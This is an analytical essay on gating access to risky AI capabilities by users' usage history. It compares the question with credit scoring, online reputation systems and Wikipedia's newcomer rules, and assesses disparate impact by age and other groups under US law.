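A person with no credit record can offer a deposit instead. With a *secured card*, a customer might deposit $200 and receive a $200 credit limit. The bank can keep the deposit if she doesn't pay her bill, and her payments build a credit record. This only works for people who can spare the deposit.

A newcomer can also become an *authorised user* on a relative's card, which can put the relative's payment history into her file. She needs a relative with good credit, and the bureau has to attach the account to the right person. Lenders collect few details about authorised users, and people in the industry told Brevoort and colleagues that these accounts often end up in separate fragments of a file.

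The best evidence concerns *credit-builder loans*, in which the customer makes payments before receiving the money. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, studied one at a credit union in St Louis. The credit union put $600 in a locked account, the customer paid about $54 a month for a year, and the credit union released $50 to her after each payment. It reported her payments to the credit bureaus as it would for an ordinary loan.

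The researchers randomly divided 1,531 interested customers into two groups. The first could open the loan immediately, while the second had to take an online course of about 50 minutes first. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had opened a loan, compared with 12% of the second, even though staff often waived the course and only six people started it. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of the loan.

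On average, the offer of immediate access had no measurable effect. The chance of having a score rose by 1.8 percentage points and existing scores fell by 1.9 points, both within the margin of error. But after six months, scores had risen by about 15 points among the third of customers with the least recent instalment borrowing and fallen by about 17 points among the third with the most. The customers whose scores fell had fallen behind on loans they already had. By 18 months the researchers could no longer detect such differences.

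CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020) splits the results of the same trial by whether people already had debt. Opening the loan made those without debt 24% more likely to have a score. Their scores also rose 60 points more than those of borrowers with debt, though the difference is only about 12 points if the comparison includes everyone offered the loan. The loan is meant to help people prove they are reliable, but about 39% of borrowers paid late at least once, and a late payment stays on a US credit report for seven years.

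Rent is a more natural source of evidence, since many people without loans have paid it for years. GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must Have Amenity for Credit Conscious Renters* (2025) reports that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of rent reporting with partners that included Esusu and TransUnion. Tenants who opted in to a scheme that reported payments but not missed ones were 12% more likely to reach a credit score of at least 601, according to The Real Deal's *Tenant rent payment reporting on the rise*. This figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 25% to 28% of tenants, or from 50% to 56%.

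Schemes that also report missed rent would be riskier for tenants with irregular incomes. A higher score is only useful if lenders act on it, and the Kansas City Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, considers it an open question whether rent reporting gives people more access to credit. It notes that 13% of renters had their rent reported in 2025.

Lenders can also look at *cash-flow data*, the records of money going into and out of a bank account. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, tested this on past lending in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025). It reported that a machine-learning model combining credit files with cash-flow data was the most accurate for every subgroup and had the highest approval rates for most of them. Cash-flow data alone added less than the switch to machine learning did. The researchers also had too little data to measure the benefit for people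 with little or no credit history, who were likely to gain the most.

### How far the comparison with AI access holds

A lender that is unsure about someone can charge a higher interest rate. Burke and colleagues cite typical rates on a four-year car loan of 16.1% for people with credit scores of 500 to 589 and 10.2% for people with scores of 620 to 659. The extra interest covers some of the lender's losses on bad loans and lets it learn from people it would otherwise refuse. In an article from Stanford GSB, Blattner has suggested that lenders could approve some people with low scores to see who repays.

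The losses from a bad loan fall mainly on the lender, which agreed to the risk, but the losses from AI misuse fall mostly on other people. An AI company could charge more to users whose risk is uncertain, but the fee wouldn't help a hospital whose systems one of them attacked. The closest equivalent to a higher interest rate is a limited version of the capability, or full access with closer monitoring. Even though lenders can charge more for risk, many still turn away anyone without a credit score.

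Lenders also find out when they were wrong to accept someone, because they record missed payments. An AI company may never learn that a user took a working exploit from a chatbot and used it elsewhere, and it may mistake a security professional's work for an attack. Without reliable data on outcomes, the company can't repeat Blattner and Nelson's test to measure how accurate its estimates are for new accounts. The rarity of dangerous users makes this harder. If 5% of borrowers default, a lender gets 50 examples to learn from in a thousand loans, whereas if one user in 100,000 is dangerous, an AI company gets only ten from a million users, even if it catches them all.

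Borrowers keep the same credit file when they change banks. Usage history normally stays with the company that collected it, so a person who has used one chatbot for five years without misuse is a newcomer on another. Thin records should therefore be much more common in AI than in lending, where only 2.7% of American adults had no file in 2020. A shared file would fix this, but a false accusation of misuse would then follow the user everywhere, as a late payment does now.

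US lenders that refuse an application must also give their main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, a right that chatbot users generally lack. Lenders can still keep their scoring formulas secret. An AI company could likewise tell a user that her account has too little history without revealing how it weighs each signal. Attackers would gain little, since they could guess the reason, but an honest user would learn that the company was not accusing her of misuse.

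Lending and AI access differ most in how much a mistake costs. Blattner and Nelson assumed that a lender loses 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, which is $80,000 on a $200,000 mortgage. If each good loan earned $6,000, the lender would break even with about 7% of borrowers defaulting. Suppose that each honest use of an AI capability is worth $100 and each successful misuse does $1 billion of damage. (The loan earnings and both AI figures are invented.) Access then does more harm than good if more than about one use in ten million is a successful misuse.

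By the rule of three, a user would need about 30 million clean interactions to show that her own rate of harmful use is below one in 10 million. At 30 interactions a day, this would take more than 2,700 years. For harms on this scale, a long personal record is almost as uninformative as a short one, so the record alone can't justify granting access after a year of regular use. Data showing that the company's users in general are safe would cover newcomers too. The comparison with lending works better for misuse that does modest harm, such as spam, because a company can tolerate some mistakes and learn from them.

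### Lessons for an AI gate

The size of the effects in lending does not carry over to AI safety checks. Mortgage lenders in Blattner and Nelson's data approved only about half of even the better-off applicants, so the average applicant was close to the cut-off and inaccurate scores often changed the decision. Most chatbot users are honest, so for capabilities where misuse would do modest harm, the average user would be well above any reasonable cut-off. Newcomers would then be refused mainly if access required confidence in each individual.

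The finding about thin credit files applies more broadly. If users' records contain little information, retraining the model on the same records will not help the service distinguish honest newcomers from dangerous ones. The service needs evidence from another source, or a way for users to produce it safely.

Before relying on new evidence, a service should check whom it harms. If the researchers had reported only the average result of the credit-builder trial, it would have looked like a harmless failure, and they would have missed the borrowers it hurt. The trial also suggests that small obstacles put people off. A service that offers honest users a step-up check should record how many never start it, since they may be no riskier than those who finish.

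## What newcomers pay in online reputation systems

Lenders check applicants' identities, so a borrower who defaults can't easily reapply as someone new. But many online services accept anyone with a new email address, so a user with a bad record can abandon it and return as a newcomer. Such a service has reason to restrict newcomers both because they have little history and because some may be people it has already banned.

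*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes cases of deception in online support groups. One woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. After the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her, and then joined another. In a separate case, a girl who said she was 15 deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. The group then began checking that members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

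### Why free new identities make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem as a game in which many players meet in random pairs each round. Each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. Cheating therefore always earns a player one point more in that round than cooperating would. After each round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is using it.

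When players have to keep their names, a mild rule is enough to make them cooperate. Everyone cheats for one round against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperates with everyone else. A player who cheats gains one point and loses two in the next round, so cheating loses points overall and players can trust newcomers immediately. When new names are free, a player who cheats keeps the point and avoids the punishment by changing names.

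In theory, the players could instead punish everyone by ending all cooperation for good after a single offence, which would deter cheating even if names were free. But in a large population cooperation would collapse almost at once, because somebody commits an offence in almost every round. People press the wrong key or lose their connection in the middle of a game, and a few enjoy causing trouble.

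A more robust convention is what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Veterans with clean records cooperate with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who must accept it. A cheat who changes names is treated as a newcomer again. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds to make changing names unprofitable. This lowers the average score from 1 point a round to about 0.95.

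Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Veterans must be better off than newcomers by at least the gain from cheating, or they would benefit from cheating and starting again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this difference is for veterans to take from newcomers, because a veteran gains one of the two points that the newcomer loses. On eBay at the time, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

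Withholding features from new accounts is a more wasteful form of dues, because newcomers lose those features without any benefit to veterans. But the model also provides a better argument for doing it than how little a service knows about new users. The disadvantage of starting again with a new account deters established users from cheating, so a service would need that disadvantage even if it had data showing that all its current newcomers were honest.

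### How long probation has to last

In a simple example with invented figures, someone can gain 50 by cheating and returning under a new name, and a user loses 5 for each day of probation. Probation must then last at least 10 days to deter the cheating, and every honest newcomer loses the same 50. For a gain of 500 it must last 100 days, and for a gain of 50,000 more than 27 years. Probation is therefore better at deterring abuses with a small gain, such as spam, than those with a large one.

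Probation is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it does to honest users, and abuse can do far more damage than the abuser gains. Suppose a 10-day probation deters ten cheats for every 1,000 honest people who join a service. The honest newcomers lose 50,000 in total, so probation is worthwhile if each cheat would have done more than 5,000 of damage. The case for probation is strongest against abusers who gain little but harm others a lot, such as bored vandals.

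The calculation also assumes that everyone loses the same amount from a day of probation. An honest user with a deadline this week may lose much more than 5 a day, while a patient attacker can keep 20 new accounts waiting and lose almost nothing, or buy old ones. Friedman and Resnick point out that when people differ in what they stand to gain, even the best level of dues can exclude some honest players and still fail to deter some cheats.

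Their proof depends on other assumptions that may not hold for an AI service. In the game, everyone sees each offence by the next round, whereas a company may never discover that someone misused its chatbot. Players also don't know when they will leave, so they always have a reason to protect their reputation. Someone who needs a dangerous capability only once has no such reason, because losing the account afterwards is no punishment. On the other hand, players can change names freely, whereas a company that recognises a banned user's phone or payment card can make returning harder without making newcomers wait.

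### Entry fees and one identity per person

Friedman and Resnick proposed two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is an entry fee for each new name, which cheats would have to pay again to return under another name. If the operator shared the fees equally among the members, the average honest member would get her money back. But some people might then stay only for the payments, and those who left early would never recover their fee.

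If the operator keeps the money, the fee shuts out people who can't afford it. In one example, a sum worth one point to a poor player is worth a hundredth of a point to a wealthy player. A wealthy player gains one point by cheating, so a fee large enough to outweigh that gain would be worth at least 100 points to a poor player. The poor player can expect only about ten points from the whole game, so she won't join.

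They also mentioned a bond, which a member would get back unless a central authority found that she had broken the rules. They saw the need for a central authority as a drawback because many internet users distrusted such authorities. An AI company already judges its users' conduct, so it could operate a bond more easily. However, an honest user who was flagged by mistake would then lose money as well as access, and like a secured credit card, the bond would only help people with cash to spare.

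Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to give each person a single pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies one name for her, without learning which name it is. They compare the method to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts her chosen name inside, and the intermediary signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other members can then see that the name is genuine and that its owner can't get another. In their model, this restores full cooperation without dues for newcomers, and nobody has to reveal their identity to the group.

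The scheme only works if people can't borrow someone else's identity to get a second name. Someone also has to decide how much a single name covers. If one name covered the whole internet, a person's bad reputation would follow her everywhere, but so would everything she had written in a support group for alcoholics.

### What a first chance is worth to a newcomer

The best measurement of what newcomers lose comes from a hiring experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace. Employers there, most of them American, hired people around the world for remote work and rated them publicly from one to five. Pallais (2013, *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*) invited nearly 10,000 low-paid data-entry workers to apply for a job of up to ten hours. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random. About three-quarters of those she hired had never had a job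 on the site.

She gave everyone who did the work a rating based on speed, accuracy, punctuality and how well they followed instructions. Half of the people she hired were to receive at most a bland comment with their rating, as is usual on the site. The table compares how this half and the applicants she didn't hire fared over the next two months, excluding the job she gave them.

| | Not hired | Hired, with an ordinary review |
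|---|---|---|
| No earlier jobs: share who found work | 12% | 30% |
| No earlier jobs: average earnings | $10 | $27 |
| Earlier jobs: share who found work | 55% | 53% |
| Earlier jobs: average earnings | $121 | $101 |

One small job nearly tripled the earnings of people without a record. It made no statistically significant difference to those who already had one.

The timing suggests that the rating caused the improvement. While the workers were doing the job, other employers could see that Pallais had hired them but not how she had rated them, and the workers were no more likely than the control group to get other jobs. They became more likely to get other jobs in the week after their ratings appeared. Ten hours of typing is also too little practice to explain such a large effect.

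The newcomers' work was also about as good as the veterans', since their ratings did not differ significantly. Employers still had some reason for caution, because about 18% of the people Pallais hired neither returned the file nor logged any hours. A record can also lower a worker's earnings. The other half of the people she hired were eligible for a detailed review if they scored at least four. Those whose review disclosed a missed deadline earned about $35 less over two months than similar workers whose review omitted it.

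The workers Pallais hired seem to have displaced few others. She compared types of work that her hiring had affected to different degrees, and estimated that total hours on the site rose by 950 a week, almost as much as the 1,010 extra hours her hires worked. This comparison was not randomised, and it also suggests that wages fell.

Pallais argues that employers hire too few newcomers because the first employer pays to find out who is good, and the public rating then helps its competitors. An AI company has less of this problem, since it keeps its users' histories to itself and benefits from what it learns. But its mistakes can do far more damage than hers, since she spent only about $17 and five minutes of supervision on each worker.

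### What wikis lose when they require accounts

Keeping newcomers out can also hurt existing members. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis (websites that readers can edit) hosted by Wikia, now Fandom. All had let people edit without an account, then suddenly required one. Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before the change with the eight weeks after, adjusting for each wiki's existing trend.

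They counted an edit as bad if another user later *reverted* it, meaning that they restored the page to its earlier state. In a typical wiki, the number of bad edits fell from 44 a week to 10, a drop of 77%. The number of edits that nobody reverted fell from 617 to 409, a drop of 34%. The requirement therefore prevented most of the abuse, but the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. (The paper says seven, which appears to be the ratio of all lost edits to bad ones.)

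People who already had accounts also made about a third fewer good edits, although the new rule only required them to log in. Hill and Shaw think that contributions from strangers, even poor ones, prompt regular members to add and improve content. The number of people making their first edit with an account seemed to rise from 6.6 to 8.1 a week, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out the largest wikis.

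The study had no control group. The wikis' administrators had requested or agreed to the change, so other wikis might respond differently. Results also varied widely around the average, with good edits increasing in 50 of the 136 wikis. Some of the fall in reverts may have come from losing unregistered users who undid other people's vandalism, though they had made only 7.5% of such corrections.

The size of the loss is striking because a free account is a very low barrier compared with months of probation. But an AI service might lose a smaller share of its honest users, since a person who needs a chatbot for work has more reason to persist than a volunteer correcting a comma on a wiki, who may not bother if it takes an extra minute. Hill and Shaw also accept that the loss could be worthwhile if each bad act did enormous damage, which vandalism on a wiki doesn't do.

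Wikipedia has tried something closer to a tenure rule. For six months from September 2017, its English edition let people publish new articles directly only if their account was at least four days old and had made at least ten edits. Newer users could still edit existing articles and submit drafts for review. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found no clear fall in the number of newcomers who joined or stayed, while volunteers had fewer unsuitable articles to delete. Some of the work shifted to reviewing drafts, and the queue of drafts grew. Editors made the rule permanent in 2018.

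This trial is the better evidence for gates. Unlike the wikis that required accounts, Wikipedia restricted only one action that often caused trouble and gave newcomers another way to do it, which may be why newcomers stayed. Active editors could also qualify quickly, although someone who edits once a month would need about ten months.

### Whether anonymous newcomers do more damage

Wikipedia also tries to block edits from everyone who uses Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. The site identifies editors without accounts only by their address, and a Tor user can easily get a new one, so these addresses are about the easiest pseudonyms to replace. But the block often failed. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) found 11,363 edits that got through between 2007 and 2018,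 and compared them with edits that other groups made in the same months.

Between 2007 and 2013, other editors reverted 41% of Tor users' edits to Wikipedia articles. The figure was 30% for other people without accounts, 35% for people making their first edit with an account, and 5.5% for registered editors with earlier edits. But Tor users were unusually likely to undo other people's work, and editors reversed more than two-thirds of those attempts. When Tran and colleagues excluded those edits from every group, 64% of Tor users' edits survived, compared with 65% of first edits made with an account.

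Editors may also be quicker to revert someone they distrust. To avoid this bias, the researchers and two colleagues judged a sample of edits without seeing who had made them. They classed 70% of Tor users' edits as harmless, compared with 72% for other people without accounts and 65% for first-time editors. The paper describes neither group as significantly different from Tor users, but its regression shows that first-time editors did significantly worse. The regression also implies a figure of about 93% for registered editors who had edited before.

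On these figures, a perfect block on Tor would lose seven harmless edits for every three damaging ones it stopped. A site that considered this worthwhile would have an even stronger case for blocking everyone's first edit, which would leave it with no new editors. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined Tor users' edits individually and also found that many met Wikipedia's expectations for editors.

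The high score of registered editors supports using history as a signal, since first-time editors' contributions were about five times as likely to be damaging. But the experienced group leaves out the many people who made bad first edits and never came back, so the comparison can't show whether making newcomers wait would improve their edits.

Some Tor users did behave as Friedman and Resnick's model predicts. Wikipedia forbids editors from undoing others' work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 violations from single Tor addresses, and as many as 102 when they counted people who seemed to be switching addresses to avoid detection. They found only 13 when they searched around the edits of all three comparison groups. Easily replaced pseudonyms therefore made this abuse easier, even though most Tor users' edits were harmless. The Tor users who got past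 Wikipedia's block may also differ from those who would arrive if Wikipedia lifted it.

### Judging the edit as well as the editor

A site can also check the edit itself for damage. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studies such a tool on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, and the tool puts a coloured flag on edits that score above certain thresholds. Volunteers who check recent edits see the flag, but they also see whether the editor has an account and a profile page, which newcomers often lack.

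Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost equally suspicious, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold shows the effect of the flag. The table gives the average share of edits that volunteers reverted on either side of the lowest threshold, labelled "maybe damaging".

| | Just below, no flag | Just above, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Editor without an account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Editor with an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
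| Account without a profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

When edits were not flagged, volunteers were about three times as likely to revert people without accounts as registered editors, even though the model had given their edits similar scores. The difference was much smaller when edits were flagged, but people without accounts were also reverted more often than without a flag. The gap narrowed because volunteers started reverting edits by registered editors that they would otherwise have let through, which prevents more damage but does not help newcomers.

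Among people with accounts, the flag instead widened the gap between those with and without a profile page, from under two percentage points to almost eleven. Volunteers may have treated the flag and the missing page as two separate warnings, but the study can't establish this because profile pages weren't assigned at random.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked for unfair reverts, which they defined as reverts that a third editor later undid. For people without accounts, the flag reduced the share of unfair reverts from 3.1% to 2.8% at the middle threshold, with a similar small fall at the highest. The researchers detected no change for people without a profile page.

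The scoring model was itself biased against people without accounts, even though the volunteers who labelled edits for its training could not see who had made them. Its developers had also trained it on edits by established editors, which they assumed were harmless and did not check. This may have contributed to the bias, because such a model can learn to treat the habits of established users as signs of safety.

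## Occasional users and the test for disparate impact

A gate that requires 300 interactions in 90 days does not check users' ages. But if older people use a chatbot less often than younger people, the gate will refuse a larger share of older people, including some who have done nothing wrong. This is *disparate impact*, an unequal effect on a group from a rule that does not mention the group.

Intentional discrimination depends on the company's reasons. If the company set the threshold at 300 to keep older people out, it would be discriminating intentionally, even though the rule and its results would be the same.

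Disparate impact also differs from unequal error rates. Suppose a service has two groups of 1,000 users, with 100 dishonest people in the first and 300 in the second. A gate that made no mistakes would admit 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, so its effect would be unequal even though its error rates were equal. A gate that admitted 70% of each group would have an equal effect, but it would hold back at least 200 honest people in the first group and perhaps none in the second.

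Groups may also differ in how much they need a capability. If few retired people want a tool for finding software flaws, few will have it under any rule. The most useful comparison is therefore among honest people who want the capability. Low use is weak evidence that someone doesn't want it, since they may need it badly but only once a year.

### Comparing pass rates

In 1978, US agencies adopted guidelines that include a rule of thumb for hiring tests, called the four-fifths rule. A test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

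To apply this to a gate, suppose two groups of users are equally honest, but the median member of the first has 240 interactions in 90 days and the median member of the second has 150. In both groups, most people use the service lightly and a few use it very heavily. A *lognormal* distribution has this shape, because the logarithms of people's usage follow a bell curve. With a spread (sigma) of 1.2, about two-thirds of each group have between 0.3 and 3.3 times their group's median. The share of a group that passes a threshold T is:

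pass rate = 1 − Φ(ln(T / median) / 1.2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The thresholds in the table are close to the numbers of clean interactions needed to rule out violation rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

| Interactions required in 90 days | First group passes | Second group passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 87.9% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| 300 | 42.6% | 28.2% | 0.66 |
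| 3,000 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.36 |

Only the lowest of the three thresholds satisfies the four-fifths rule. Both groups are equally honest, so the difference in their pass rates has nothing to do with how dangerous their members are.

The ratio falls because the share of people who reach the threshold drops faster as the threshold rises. The first group's median is 1.6 times the second's, so the second group's pass rate at a threshold of 300 equals the first group's at 480. In the first group, 66% of the people who reach 300 also reach 480, but only 36% of those who reach 3,000 also reach 4,800. If the groups are the same size, the first makes up 60% of the people who pass at 300 and 74% of those who pass at 3,000.

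Whether stricter thresholds widen the relative gap between two groups depends on how usage is distributed. Suppose the groups differ only in scale. If usage followed a pure power law, a common pattern with a few very heavy users, the ratio of the groups' pass rates would stay the same at every high threshold. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, counted the days on which people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. The counts followed a power law that drops more steeply among the most active users. In data like these, stricter thresholds would widen the relative gap.

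In percentage points, however, the gap shrinks from 14 at the 300 threshold to about one at the 3,000 threshold, because the strictest gate refuses almost everyone. The four-fifths rule does not capture this change because it uses only the ratio of pass rates. It also misses large differences in refusal rates when most people pass. If a gate admits 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, which satisfies the rule, but the gate refuses the second group five times as often.

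Sample size also matters. If five of ten people pass in one group and three of ten in another, the ratio is 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. With ten million users in each group, even a ratio of 0.96 can't be chance, and it may mean several hundred thousand extra refusals.

### Who uses AI less often

Surveys often report how many people have adopted AI, but whether adopters meet a volume threshold depends on how often they use it. A group can rank higher on one measure and lower on the other. The Pew Research Center asked about both in a February 2026 survey of US adults. The table combines figures from its *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). The last two columns divide one set of figures by the other.

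| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Daily users as a share of users | Ratio to ages 30–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% | 0.84 |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% | 1.00 |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% | 0.81 |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% | 0.55 |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but users aged 30 to 49 are more likely to use them daily. Limiting access to daily users would clearly fail the four-fifths rule for people aged 65 and over. The result for people aged 50 to 64 is too close to call, because Pew rounds its figures and any survey has sampling error. Pew's categories also don't measure volume precisely, since someone who asks one question a day and someone who sends 15 messages in one sitting may give the same answer.

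Older people seem to use AI less often in Saudi Arabia too. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) surveyed 306 users and found that 45% used AI daily, compared with around 29% of those aged 45 to 60. Work may be part of the reason. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and found that the share who used AI for work or study fell by 5.7 percentage points with each decade of age. If retired people use AI less because they don't need it for work, a volume threshold partly measures whether someone has a job.

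The evidence about men and women is less clear. *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (2026) found no significant difference in how often male and female users in two online programming courses used AI, and the women's averages were slightly higher in both. It found no significant differences by age or education either. But only 37 men in one course and 46 in the other used AI, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who choose a programming course are also not typical users.

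*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that Italian chatbot users differed by sex and age in how many kinds of task they used AI for, while differences by education were small. People who use AI for more kinds of task don't necessarily use it more often. A programmer, for example, may use a chatbot all day for one task.

Even a survey that asks how often people use AI may define frequent use too loosely to be useful here. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) counted people as frequent users if they used AI at least once a week, because few respondents in 2023 and 2024 used it more often. The researchers warn that this standard may seem low by 2026. Someone who used AI once a week would have about 13 sessions in 90 days and would need about 23 interactions in each to reach 300.

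Much of the evidence on income concerns adoption. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used Americans' browsing records to compare the share of households in each income group that had ever used ChatGPT. Browsing records are more reliable than people's memories, but the ones in this study cover only websites visited on home computers, so they leave out phone apps and use at work. The measure also counts a household that tried ChatGPT once the same as one that uses it every day.

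*Prevalence, Devices Used, Reasons for Use, Trust, Barriers, and Challenges* (2025) measures how often students in the Philippines use AI. About 53% used it rarely and only 11% daily, and 93% used free versions. The researchers suggest that limited money may contribute to the infrequent use, but they also think AI may not have suited the students' academic needs.

### What company data can and cannot show

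AI companies can count messages instead of asking people to remember how many they sent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, publishes statistics from a sample of ChatGPT messages. The statistics cover only plans that individuals usually manage, so someone who uses ChatGPT all day through an employer's account and once a week at home counts as a light user.

The published age figures give each group's share of all messages. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that users under 35 sent the largest share. This could be because there are more of them, because each sends more messages, or both. Age is self-reported, and the figures leave out people who didn't give their age.

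OpenAI does not collect users' gender, so it guesses it from first names and counts only names that belong to one sex more than 95% of the time. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most usage worldwide. They send more messages than people with typically masculine names in countries such as Brazil and Poland, but fewer in countries such as Pakistan and Mali. A single global usage threshold could therefore put women at a disadvantage in some countries and men in others, though these totals don't show how often the average woman or man uses ChatGPT.

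Comparisons between countries have the same limitation. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person, including people who never use ChatGPT. If 10% of people in one country each send 100 messages a month and 50% of people in another each send 20, both countries average 10 messages a month per person. But only users in the first country would reach 300 messages in 90 days.

OpenAI's guide to the contents of its first public data files does not include disability, income or education. A company could fill this gap by asking a random sample of its users about these characteristics and comparing the share of each group that passes its safety check. It would have to collect sensitive information, but only from volunteers and only for this test.

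New users might also become heavy users over time, which would make the disadvantage temporary. OpenAI reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. But OpenAI excluded users who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account, and an average can rise because a few people use the service much more.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 individual Copilot users over six months of 2024 and found that their habits changed very little. Those who became heavy users already behaved differently in their first conversations. The data come from an older chatbot attached to a search engine, but they suggest that many light users will stay light, so a volume threshold may keep them out permanently.

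They also found that people who were active on more days had more conversations per active day and sent more messages per conversation. Someone with twice as many active days as another user will therefore usually have sent more than twice as many messages, so counting days instead of messages would again narrow the gap.

A company should also be careful when it uses public data to estimate normal use. Many researchers use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains far too many expert users and automated requests. A threshold that looks modest in that collection may exclude many ordinary people.

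### Why regular use is a separate requirement

A gate may also require steady use, for example activity in at least ten of the past 13 weeks. Two people with the same total can then get different results. Suppose one user has an average of five interactions a week, scattered at random. She is almost certain to pass. If another has the same average but uses the service in sittings of five, about once a week at random, she has slightly less than one chance in four. (The rule and both users are invented.)

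Many honest people use AI in bursts. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a chatbot for physics students that received 92 requests on the day of an exam in September 2024. Small peaks earlier that month reached only 16 and 19 requests a day. A service that looked only at usage patterns might find this surge suspicious, although the exam explains it.

The same could happen to a tax adviser who sends 1,000 messages in March and almost none in July. She would meet a volume threshold in the spring but fail a regularity rule by autumn. A carer might stop using a chatbot for two months while a parent is in hospital, and a newly diagnosed patient might send 200 questions in a fortnight after years of hardly using one. A nurse on rotating shifts may use AI every day and still look irregular if the service measures regularity by time of day.

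As in login security, a gap in activity is a reason to check that an account still belongs to the same person. A step-up identity check can do this without making the returning user rebuild her record.

People who need AI only in an emergency fare worst. A technician at a small clinic, for example, may never have asked a chatbot about security until attackers encrypt the patient records one night. She then needs immediate help analysing the malicious software, but any gate based on past use will refuse her. A comparison of pass rates would count her as one refusal among thousands, although that refusal might do more harm than all the others combined.

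### Whether US law covers access to AI

American courts developed disparate-impact law mainly in employment cases, starting with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional test under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination:

1. The person suing must show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity.
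2. The employer can defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

If this test applied to the invented 300-interaction gate, the ratio of 0.66 could help with the first step, but only if the second group shared a characteristic that the law protects, such as race or sex, which occasional use is not. The company would then have to show that usage history helps it prevent misuse. Finally, the person suing might propose another way to qualify, such as an identity check, and the company could reply that the alternative would be less effective.

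However, the test applies only where a law allows disparate-impact claims. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted such claims, covering employment, age discrimination at work, and housing. None of them creates a general right to equal access to a chatbot. The clearest gap in the usage data is by age, and federal protection against age discrimination mostly covers areas such as jobs, credit and programmes that receive federal money.

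Disability law may offer broader protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars businesses open to the public from using eligibility rules that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the rules are necessary. A person whose illness causes long gaps in use might argue that requiring regular use does this. But courts disagree about whether the law covers businesses that exist only online, and the company could argue that its rule was necessary for safety.

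A gate could also matter indirectly, in claims about a job or a loan rather than access to the chatbot. If an employer judged staff by work that required a restricted AI tool, workers the gate excluded might have a claim against the employer. A lender that used chatbot history to decide who gets a loan would have to comply with credit law.

### How the law has changed since April 2025

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (23 April 2025) told all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. It argues that the threat of lawsuits pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results to avoid liability. The order left the underlying laws in place, since only Congress can repeal them, and private individuals can still sue where those laws allow it.

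The order's argument has some force against setting different thresholds by race. A company that required 300 interactions from one racial group and 190 from another might equalise their pass rates, but it would be treating people differently because of their race. It could avoid this by lowering the threshold for everyone or offering everyone another way to qualify.

Agencies have since withdrawn many of these rules. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change in July. The Education Department will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discrimination only if the harm is intentional.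 This could affect students whose schools give them AI tools with restrictions based on past use.

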